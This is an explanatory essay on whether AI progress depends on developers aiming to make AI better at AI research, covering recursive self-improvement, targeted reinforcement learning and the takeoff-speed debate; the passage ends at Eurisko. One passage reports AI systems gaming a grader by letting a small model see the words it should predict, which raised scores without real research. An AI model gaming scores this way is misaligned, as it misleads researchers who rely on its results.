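# Does AI progress depend on anyone trying to make AI better at building AI?

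## How AI systems get better, and what the question asks

AI research, as used here, includes both the science and the engineering of building better artificial intelligence systems, such as choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and training models. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do a growing share of it at the leading companies, so a better system can help its makers build the next one sooner. It is an open question how much this progress depends on developers aiming for it. AI systems might get better at AI research as a by-product of training for other things, or developers might have to train them for it on purpose.

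### What goes into a better model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training sets those values. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the values slightly after each error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Somebody has to pick those tasks, so a decision to aim for a particular skill is easiest to see at this stage.

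Four inputs determine how good a model is. Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Data means text for pretraining and scorable tasks for reinforcement learning. Algorithms include the model's design, the training procedure and the code that uses the chips efficiently. Human research labour produces better algorithms and much of the data. Total staff at the frontier laboratories roughly doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, though that count includes non-researchers.

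Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so if a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the pretraining accuracy of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Other estimates in their paper range from a factor of 3 per year for pretraining alone to 3.5 or even 10 per year for the whole training process. The estimates probably vary so widely partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Analysts usually infer it from the gain in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain.

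The inputs also depend on one another. One study reviewed by Cunningham and colleagues found that efficiency rose by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at frontier scale, which suggests that some improvements help only once there is enough compute to exploit them. Beren Millidge, whom they also cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Testing ideas also takes experimental compute, which is computing power used to try things out rather than to train the final model. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and to training that never fed directly into a public product.

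The work of AI research and development falls roughly under two job titles, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiencies, and build the datasets and simulated environments on which models train. At the time of the workshop, AI systems seemed to help most with the engineering, especially with code. One participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

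### Good's explosion

That anecdote is a small example of a feedback loop. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, human labour and AI capabilities together improve algorithms. Better algorithms and training compute raise AI capabilities, which then help improve the algorithms further.

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described the extreme form of this loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and he wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Roman Yampolskiy quotes the passage at length in *From Seed AI to Technological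 Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015).

Better machines lead to an intelligence explosion only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the "proportionality thesis" in 2010, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes it among the many formulations it collects. If each improvement instead makes the next one harder to find, self-improvement can continue but slow down. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own code. The first pass might gain 20% and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero.

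Cunningham and colleagues raise the same objection against Good. Their objection is supported by industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that in the most extreme outcome, capabilities can head towards infinity within a finite time only if the time taken to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Whether the loop produces an explosion therefore depends on how strong the feedback is.

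Good did not need to ask whether anyone was trying to make AI better at building AI, because the machine he imagined is better than people at everything, including designing machines. Current AI systems are much more uneven. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account by the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing goals. With such systems, nobody can assume that skill at AI research will come with other skills.

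### Rival meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

People usually call the loop "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s. They use it in at least three senses.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement includes any contribution AI makes to building AI. Two of the *Economics* paper's authors, in a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, say that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use the term this way. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, describes it as "when AI systems help train their successors". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likewise applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. By this standard, recursive self-improvement is plainly under way, since frontier companies use their own best models to help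 build better ones. The standard is also very low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement, and Toner and colleagues report that some observers consider AI tools for researchers no more remarkable than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

A more demanding sense requires the feedback to be strong enough to accelerate progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert names three conditions for this: models keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and friction does not cancel the gains. He doubts these conditions will hold, and forecasts "lossy" self-improvement, in which models become central to AI development but the trend still looks closer to a straight line than an exponential. Yampolskiy proposed an older and similarly strict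 test, that a system must get better at improving itself. A system that bought more of the type of memory it already has would not pass, but one that engineered a faster type would.

The third sense is full autonomy. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says no such system exists yet. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote that account, uses two definitions in his newsletter. In *Import AI 460* (2026), he calls full autonomy the "maximalist" version and gives it a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A month earlier, in *Import AI 455* (2026), he called it "no-human-involved AI R&D". His "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, which falls between mere feedback and sustained acceleration, and he thinks it has already started at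 Anthropic. So an announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean only that engineers are merging a lot more code.

Acceleration and autonomy can also occur separately. A laboratory with no human researchers could run into diminishing returns and slow down, and AI could speed up progress a great deal while people still choose the experiments. There is similar confusion in the technical literature. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" are used for fundamentally different ambitions. They separate bounded self-refinement, which levels off and is already industrial practice, from the open-ended kind.

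Cunningham and colleagues decided against using the phrase as a technical term. They instead use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This report uses that term for the strong case. The condition about outside inputs matters because companies have been multiplying their compute and staff every year, and that alone could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

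### Two yardsticks

Claims about acceleration require a measure of capability, and two are in common use. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic reports that this horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

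The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number so that models that took different tests can be compared. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the index for their own calculations but caution that both measures have flaws.

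### What "depend" could mean

Whether AI progress depends on anyone trying to make AI better at building AI can mean several things, and the answers need not agree.

The question can mean whether AI improves at all when no one is trying to make it better at building AI. It clearly does. Anthropic describes its work between 2021 and 2023 as people writing code and documents on laptops, like the staff of any other technology company. More compute, more data and human ingenuity were enough to make models much better in those years.

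The question can also mean whether AI gets good at AI research without targeted training, meaning training on tasks that developers chose because they are part of AI research. This version has a less obvious answer, which may differ from task to task. A lot of AI research is programming, and a model that learns to fix bugs in ordinary software has presumably learned something useful for fixing them in a training run. It is harder to say what ordinary training would teach a model about choosing which of fifty possible experiments to run on the available chips.

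The question can also mean whether progress accelerates without anyone aiming for that. AI that is good at research is not enough to accelerate progress, because experiments still need compute and someone may still have to check the results. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code.

People often confuse these questions and count evidence about one as evidence about another. For example, a rising time horizon shows that AI is improving, but by itself it doesn't show whether the cause was more chips, cleverer people or help from AI, or whether the developers were trying to make AI better at research.

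### The argument in outline

AI systems were slow to become useful for AI research, but until recently few developers were training them for it. The argument that effort matters starts here. On this view, progress was slow because hardly anyone tried, so the slowness is poor evidence that the task is hard. It is not evidence that the task is easy either, because the difficulty of something hardly anyone has attempted is mostly unknown.

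Developers are now trying to make AI better at building AI. OpenAI, for example, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If lack of effort was the main obstacle, AI's progress on research tasks should speed up more than general improvement in AI would explain.

Finally, the effort could matter even if it doesn't produce a system that outdoes the best human researchers. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to judge which problems are worth pursuing, people can focus on those judgements and leave the rest of the work to Claude, so each person directs far more research than before. How much faster AI would then improve depends on the parts of the process that Claude does not speed up, including the wait for experiments to finish.

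## What counts as deliberately trying

AI may get better at AI research at a company that wants a better chatbot, at one that sells a programming assistant, and at one that has promised an automated researcher. Whether all three were trying to achieve this depends on what "trying" means. This section sorts developers' choices into five degrees of deliberateness, based on how directly they aim at AI research. The degrees describe effort rather than results, because a lot of effort can produce little and large gains can come without any effort aimed at them.

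### Five degrees of deliberateness

The lowest degree of trying is to improve models generally, with no thought of AI research. From about 2019, developers trained ever larger language models on a broad range of text from the internet. The models got better at many things at once, and some, such as writing code, turned out to help researchers.

Researchers can also use a general model as a tool. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 the code for two small training problems and asked for ideas to improve it. The models turned their ideas into code, an automated system ran the experiments, and the models saw the results before proposing more. Within ten rounds, the search found a way of training a small maths model that raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the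 best student in a Stanford graduate class. On the other problem, training a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, the search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues were trying to get AI to do research, but they didn't retrain the models, so they weren't making them better at it.

At the third degree, a company builds a product whose skills overlap with AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give Codex, AntiGravity and Claude Code as examples. These are coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, and Chan and colleagues call software engineering a key component of AI research and development. The size of the overlap depends on how much of AI research is programming. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part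 I)*, Dean Ball assumes, without showing it, that a great deal of the work is software engineering.

The fourth degree is targeted training. In the job advertisement *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), Anthropic seeks people to design coding tasks and automatic scores for its models. One focus area is fast code for accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The start-up Preference Model is more explicit in *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments* (2026). It builds training tasks in machine learning research and engineering to automate that work, and says it is partnering with leading AI laboratories.

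In the most deliberate cases, a company sets up a programme to build an automated researcher, a system that can carry out whole research projects. OpenAI's programme is the best known. Clark also lists two start-ups: Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $500 million to automate AI research, and Mirendil, which wants to build systems that excel at AI research.

One company can do all of these at once. OpenAI trains general models, sells a coding agent and has an automated-researcher programme. So it makes more sense to ask how deliberate a particular decision was than how deliberate a whole company is.

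### How targeted training works

Most targeted training is reinforcement learning on research tasks, with a grader that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain gathered input from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter. They explain that each task takes place in an environment, which determines the actions the model can take (running code, searching documents, clicking buttons) and their results.

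For example, Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asks them to make the program run as fast as possible. The score is how many times faster the new version runs. Clark reports that the average score rose from 2.9 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that a human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a score of 4. Anthropic publishes these figures as an evaluation, a test of what a model can do, but a developer could use the same kind of task and score to train a model.

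Suppose a model makes four attempts, and its programs run 1.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 2.0 times as fast as the original. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the training program subtracts the group's average score, 1.3, from each score, giving −0.3, −0.1, −0.3 and +0.7. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores.) It then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in the fourth attempt and less likely to repeat those in the other three. Over many tasks, the model should pick up habits that make code faster.

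If all four attempts had scored the same, the model would have had nothing to learn from. Developers therefore look for hard tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Several people told Barber and Denain that a model should succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to make, and by one estimate training on it costs around $2,400 in computing, so a bad task can waste more than it cost to make.

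The grader also has to be hard to game. While Si and colleagues were developing their language-model problem, the AI systems several times changed the small model's design so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. This improved the score but was useless as research. In response, the team locked the evaluation settings and made the small model predict one word fragment at a time.

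Training a model for a skill doesn't guarantee that it will gain that skill, even with a sound grader. In a second experiment, Si and colleagues retrained the openly available Qwen3-30B by rewarding its research ideas according to how well they worked in practice. Ideas whose code failed scored zero. On the maths problem, the average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. On the language-model problem, the model increasingly proposed one of two simple changes, which made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. Complicated ideas failed more often, so the training probably favoured simple ones. The experiment tested only one mid-sized model and one standard algorithm, and the big laboratories may well have better methods. Still, training for a higher average score favours reliable ideas, while research often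 depends on a single exceptional one.

Targeted training can also work by imitation. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka suggests that laboratories could record what their researchers do at the keyboard and train models to do the same. He thinks developers can directly target tasks such as turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing minor faults, checking code for bugs, spotting anomalies in data, and flagging experiments that go wrong.

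### Why tasks with quick, cheap scores come first

Some research tasks are much easier to train AI on than others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by score rather than just marked pass or fail.

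Speeding up training code has most of these properties. So does writing kernels, the low-level programs that map operations such as matrix multiplication onto a chip, though Clark cautions that kernels are unusually suitable for AI because their rewards are easy to verify. Choosing a research direction has hardly any of them. Paleka notes that evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after someone has the idea.

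Scoring research ideas takes a lot of compute, even in a miniature version of research. In Si and colleagues' language-model problem, each idea needed a 25-minute training run on eight GPUs, so a round of 128 ideas used more than 400 GPU-hours. The scores might also be misleading, because Si and colleagues did not test whether ideas that worked on the small model would work on a large one.

Wei's law is a rule of thumb, which he supports by observing that most benchmarks proposed so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that benchmarks that are hard to verify struggle to become popular, which leaves few cases that could count against the law. The economic reasoning is stronger: when scoring takes little time or money, developers can give a model far more practice with the same resources. Developers who want AI to help with research therefore have good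 reason to start with the engineering. A model that writes fast kernels but picks poor experiments may have practiced on thousands of kernel tasks and almost no tasks that involve choosing experiments.

### Paleka's three phases

Paleka divides the history of AI capabilities into three phases, according to whether developers were aiming at particular skills. Before scaling, gains were intentional, because people trained a system on a dataset for one task or even wrote the code by hand. From 2019 to 2023, gains were largely unintentional, because developers trained on broad internet data and AI improved broadly. Gains are now intentional again, and come from carefully sourced data and reinforcement learning environments. He expects a further phase in which reinforcement learning carries over somewhat to tasks that nobody trained for, but he doubts the gains will be as broad as in the scaling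 years, because the remaining skills are more specialised and less related to one another.

"Intentional" here means aimed at a particular skill, which could be translation or tax law as easily as AI research. For example, Anthropic's job advertisement *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* is for someone to train Claude on office work, on the grounds that general ability isn't enough for much of it. The return of intentional gains is therefore not by itself evidence that developers are targeting AI research.

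The dates describe fairly well where most gains in language models came from, but they are a weaker guide to what people were trying to do, because researchers were already automating parts of AI research during the supposedly unintentional years. The earlier work that Si and colleagues review includes systems that searched automatically for better neural network designs from 2017, for learning algorithms in 2020, and for optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's values in training, in 2023. Most of these systems were narrow. The network-design searches, for example, typically chose from a fixed set of components, and finding a good design did not make them better at programming or running experiments.

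The boundary at 2023 is blurry too. Barber and Denain date the current wave of reinforcement learning for capabilities to OpenAI's o1, which came out in 2024, but note that developers had already used reinforcement learning to make language models follow human preferences. The clearest public signs of training aimed at AI research are the advertisements from Preference Model and Anthropic, which date from 2026, though the work they describe may have started earlier. In 2025, Paleka thought that laboratories were probably already training on the kinds of task he lists, if their goal was to speed up their own research.

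### Hard cases

Whether training is targeted depends on why developers chose the tasks, and companies often have several reasons. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code to the public, and its own staff use Claude to build the next Claude. If Anthropic trains the model to fix bugs in ordinary software because customers will pay for that, any help with AI research is a by-product gain. The training is targeted if Anthropic adds tasks because its own researchers need the model to do them.

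The same team at Anthropic works on both general software engineering and accelerator code, which is used to build AI. The company's job posting *Research Engineer, Performance RL* is for someone who knows accelerator performance well enough to turn that knowledge into tasks that models can learn from. Whether a team is deliberately trying to make AI better at building AI therefore has to be decided task by task, and outsiders rarely see the tasks.

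Chip design differs from AI research because it adds training compute rather than improving the methods and the models. An AI system that lays out circuits could speed up AI progress a lot without being any better at AI research. Writing kernels counts as AI research, because a better kernel gets more out of an existing chip. This distinction is somewhat artificial, since better chips and better kernels both make training cheaper. A company that trains a model to design chips for its own next model is trying to make AI help build AI, even though it isn't training the model to do AI research.

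If training a model on maths also makes it better at analysing a training method, the improvement is a by-product gain. Developers like maths problems because they are simple to produce and their answers are easy to check. Even if developers hoped that maths would improve reasoning in general, the gain is still a by-product, because they did not choose the problems for being part of AI research. The benefit may be modest. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks transfer less well to other capabilities.

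### A counterfactual test

Since motives are mixed and hard to observe, it helps to ask whether and when a gain would have come if nobody had wanted AI that does AI research. Customers would still want good software, and companies would still want better models. If the gain would have arrived on the same date anyway, trying contributed nothing to it. If it would have arrived two years later, trying brought it forward by two years, and if it would never have arrived, it depended entirely on trying.

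If no one had been trying to make AI better at building AI, models would probably still have learned to fix ordinary bugs at about the same time, because coding is a huge market. The same is probably true of competition maths, which is cheap to train. Skill at writing fast code for accelerators would probably have come later, because far fewer buyers need it than need working websites, though chipmakers and cloud companies would still want it. Skill at finding better recipes for training language models might have taken much longer, since hardly anyone outside AI research has a use for it.

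The test gives no clear answer when money attracted by the goal of automating AI research also pays for other things. Clark describes hundreds of billions of dollars flowing into organisations that aim to automate AI research and development. Some of that money might not have come without this goal, and it also buys chips that make models better at everything. Without the goal, then, even gains that nobody was aiming for might have come later.

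Gains also build on each other. Once targeted training helps a model write kernels that make the next training run cheaper, it contributes to every skill of the next model. After a few generations, it may be impossible to tell which gains would have happened without targeted training.

Laboratories don't publish their lists of training tasks, and Barber and Denain found that even the companies selling training environments don't always know how their customers use them. Claude's rising scores at speeding up training code could come from practice on similar tasks, general coding practice or larger models, and readers can't tell which from the published scores.

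A controlled experiment can answer a smaller version of the question. Si and colleagues compared the same Qwen model before and after they trained it on research ideas, so they had good grounds for attributing the higher average to that training. No one can compare the whole AI industry with and without people trying, so any estimate of how much later the skill would have arrived if no one had tried depends on judging who else would have wanted it and how soon they would have paid for it.

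## The argument that slow progress only shows a lack of effort

If hardly anyone has trained AI to do AI research, its slow progress at research may not show that research is hard to automate. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A skill that nobody aims at improves slowly or erratically.
2. Until recently, almost nobody aimed at making AI good at AI research.
3. Therefore, AI's slow progress at research in the past says little about how fast it will improve once people aim at it.

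On this argument, slow progress is only weak evidence that AI research is hard to automate if nobody was trying to automate it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking that AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. If nobody tries, the probability of slow progress might be 95% if automation is easy and 99% if it is hard. Seeing slow progress should then raise this person's estimate that automation is hard from 50% to just 51%. If many people try, the probability of slow progress might be 20% if automation is easy and 90% if it is hard. Seeing slow progress should then raise the estimate from 50% to 82%.

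The argument fails if AI's skills improve steadily without anyone aiming at them, or if people were trying to improve them all along. Both are plausible.

### Christiano on chimps and humans

The idea that untargeted skills improve erratically comes from a dispute about human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split only a few million years ago, and humans became far more capable. Some people infer that AI will also make a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, responded to this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Three years later Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage and then debated it with him (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

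"Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from useful to world-changing. Christiano expected it to be gradual, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The comparison between humans and chimps seemed to count against his view, because there was no sign in the apes' history that one branch of the family would soon take over the planet.

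His answer was that chimps are nearly useless for human purposes because natural selection never favoured usefulness. A chimp's survival depends very little on inventing tools, doing science or building on what earlier generations knew. Simple changes might therefore make chimps much better at these things, and it isn't surprising that selection didn't produce those changes for so long. Selection doesn't favour skills that only distant descendants will need. It also works mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, even if the group gains a lot. Once circumstances changed and these skills began to aid survival, they could improve quickly.

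Christiano concluded from this that, in general, when a process keeps whatever scores better on a measure, that measure changes gradually, but everything else can change abruptly. He thought the same was true of technology, where "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". Since AI developers will be aiming for usefulness, he expected it to rise fairly smoothly.

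The rule explains why an untargeted skill might improve erratically, but not the other half of the premise, that it should improve slowly. It even allows for sudden leaps. The case for slowness rests on Christiano's claim in the later debate that it's easier to improve things people haven't spent much money on. One of his examples was the game of Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo pulled far ahead of earlier programs. He thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers, and that this one amounted to a few years of ordinary progress. But he admitted he didn't know the history of board-game programs in much detail.

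The argument from lack of effort also conflicts with a claim in Christiano's essay. Natural selection can switch from ignoring a trait to favouring it, but he thought nothing similar would happen in AI development as a whole. That is plausible for general usefulness, which people have always wanted from AI, but much less plausible for skill at AI research. If almost nobody aimed at this skill until recently and many people do now, the field has made the kind of switch he thought wouldn't happen. Someone who accepts both his rule and the claim that nobody was trying should therefore expect AI's research skill to improve less smoothly than its general usefulness.

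### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks the jump from chimps to humans shows that a fairly small change to a mind's design can bring competence in a huge range of fields at once, whatever natural selection favoured. Selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, yet the resulting brain, selected for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, could also build nuclear power plants. If selection could produce such broad competence as a side effect, AI developers could too.

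He also objects that Christiano's distinction between evolution and AI development weakens the evidence for a sudden jump but isn't evidence for smooth progress. In Yudkowsky's view, Christiano assumes progress is smooth by default, explains away the cases that don't fit, and returns to his assumption. Some inventions had no predecessor that was nearly as good. As Yudkowsky points out, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had almost all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

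This is a fair criticism of the smoothness claim, but Christiano also fairly complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out very little in advance. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code, Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Because his view allowed for both outcomes, it is difficult to test against the record.

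Others have questioned whether the human case is evidence about AI. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that in evolution, most of what an animal learned was lost with each generation, and that humans jumped ahead when they began to keep what earlier generations had learned. Developers already keep what a model has learned when they copy or retrain it, so AI may have no such barrier to overcome.

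There is also a technical objection to the idea that aiming at something makes progress smooth. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post responding to Christiano, pictures every possible design as a point in a landscape, with steep slopes and cliffs where a small change makes a large difference to ability. Natural selection and the usual methods for training neural networks both take small steps in whichever nearby direction improves the score most. A process that always follows the steepest route seems more likely to meet a cliff than one aimed at something else. The post adds that AI researchers aim at narrow stand-ins for intelligence, such as skill at a particular game, rather than at intelligence itself.

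A commenter defended Christiano by pointing out that natural selection may have begun to favour general intelligence only very late. Progress could have been continuous from then on, and fast only by the standards of evolution. The commenter concluded that evolution is weak evidence about AI in either direction. That seems right to me, but it leaves the premise with less support.

### Ngo's examination

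The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reasoning in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and named it the "changing selection pressures" argument. He split it into two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimps, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first claim a probability of about 50% and the second about 30%, but stressed that both estimates were very rough.

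Ngo's doubts about the animals come from the other possible reasons they lack culture. Culture may be of little use to a species until its other mental skills are good enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) holders before somebody gets it wrong. At 90% accuracy that is 10 holders, and at 95% it is 20, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long a skill survives. Ngo gave a 40% chance that such a threshold was the main reason. He gave 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour culture, and 15% to the possibility that culture was too complex for animals without human-level skills in other areas.

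Christiano's explanation also has some difficulties. Language needs a speaker and a listener, so an individual gains nothing from being the first to have it, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. But animals have overcome similar obstacles to altruism, perhaps by starting with close relatives. If an early form of culture would have been even more useful than altruism, it's odd that it didn't spread the same way. On the other hand, Ngo found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimps useful cultural skills.

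AI's weakness at research has the same three possible explanations. Developers may not have tried to improve research skill, it may have been of little use until models could program reliably, or it may have been out of reach until models had other skills. Only the first supports the argument that slow progress shows a lack of effort. If models lacked the prerequisites, trying earlier would have achieved little, and research skill could still rise suddenly once they had them, even at a laboratory that had been trying all along.

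Ngo doubts the claim about people because researchers overlook things too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about an early kind of neural network, researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks. He also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could make chimps much fitter.

Sudden jumps have been rare in other technologies, which supports Christiano's view, but Ngo thinks AI is different because training does most of the detailed design. People understand neural networks less well than engines, so they are more likely to miss an important idea. Rapid growth in computing power could also mean that an idea for using it better has a larger effect if it is found later. Developers may also be unable to specify the skill they want, and might train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the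 result carries over. In that case, wanting useful AI wouldn't ensure smooth progress towards it.

This last difficulty applies especially to research judgement, which is much harder to score than fast code. Ngo found the argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and after writing the post he had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Early effort, late effort and the overhang

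Even if Christiano is right about what happens when people aim at a skill, the consequences depend on when they start. If they start early, they will make most improvements soon after each becomes possible, so progress will look gradual. If they start late, they will have a backlog of improvements to make. This backlog is called an overhang. It is the gap between what existing methods could achieve at a task and what they have achieved so far, and it exists because nobody has aimed at the task.

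Another invented example shows how quickly an overhang can build up. Suppose AI's research skill starts at 1, and the level attainable with a serious effort doubles every year. Without that effort, actual skill grows by 10% a year as a by-product of other work. After *t* years, the attainable level is (2/1.1)^*t*, or about 1.82^*t*, times the actual level. Suppose also that once developers start trying, they take a year to catch up with the attainable level, which doubles again during that year.

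| Years before effort starts | Attainable skill | Actual skill | Gap | Growth in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 3 | 8 | 1.3 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| 5 | 32 | 1.6 | 20-fold | 40-fold |

Skill has been growing by 10% a year in every row, so an observer could not tell from that rate alone whether effort would bring a small improvement or an enormous one. The burst is also temporary, because once developers have closed the gap, skill can grow only as fast as the attainable level, which doubles each year in this example. Extrapolating from the year of catching up would badly overestimate later growth.

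The size of the overhang depends entirely on the attainable level, which nobody can observe without trying to reach it. If that level grew by 15% a year instead of doubling, a five-year delay would leave a gap of only about 25%. The argument from lack of effort therefore shows only that the slow growth of an untargeted skill doesn't rule out a large overhang.

Christiano accepted that late effort could be explosive. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he said a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI progress, for reasons that had nothing to do with its abilities, and then one day became willing. He simply didn't expect them to wait. He predicted huge investment in all the relevant technologies, and said that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if a field that had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history then spent $1 trillion in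 a single year. (He also expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come well before AI that is great at it, which Yudkowsky disputed.)

### Paleka's forecast of steady progress

Paleka applied similar reasoning to the AI industry in 2025 and concluded that AI research is the one job where a large overhang is unlikely. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, he claims that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and that other skills matter to them mainly as a way of raising money. With such constant pressure on research tasks, it would be odd if easy gains remained. Delays in automating AI research are therefore "real", meaning they reflect difficulty rather than neglect.

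He expects jobs such as teaching and writing novels to change more abruptly than AI research, because companies will get to them later and then automate them quickly. He thinks that for a year or two before this happens, publicly available models will perform well below their potential on work unrelated to AI research. As evidence that companies' attention is uneven, he notes that coding agents were basically the only competent agents the industry had produced at the time.

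If Paleka is right, lack of effort can explain slow progress only before the laboratories began to try. Slow progress after that is evidence that the work is hard. His forecast of steady progress should also apply only after any initial catching up, because constant pressure can't prevent a backlog that built up before the pressure began.

Paleka's description of the industry is probably too simple. Companies also earn money from office work, and Anthropic has advertised for staff to train Claude on it, so research is not the only job under pressure to be automated. More importantly, pressure to automate AI research as a whole doesn't necessarily reach every part of it. Paleka says that nobody really knows how to train for research taste or for coming up with ideas. A better training method for those skills could therefore still bring a large improvement, even at laboratories that have worked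 on the rest of the job for years. He claims only that the automation of AI research should be steadier than that of other intellectual work, and leaves open whether it will be smooth throughout.

### Eurisko

Researchers have been building programs that improve their own methods since at least the 1970s, so it is not quite true that almost nobody tried until recently. The best known of these programs is Eurisko, by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University.

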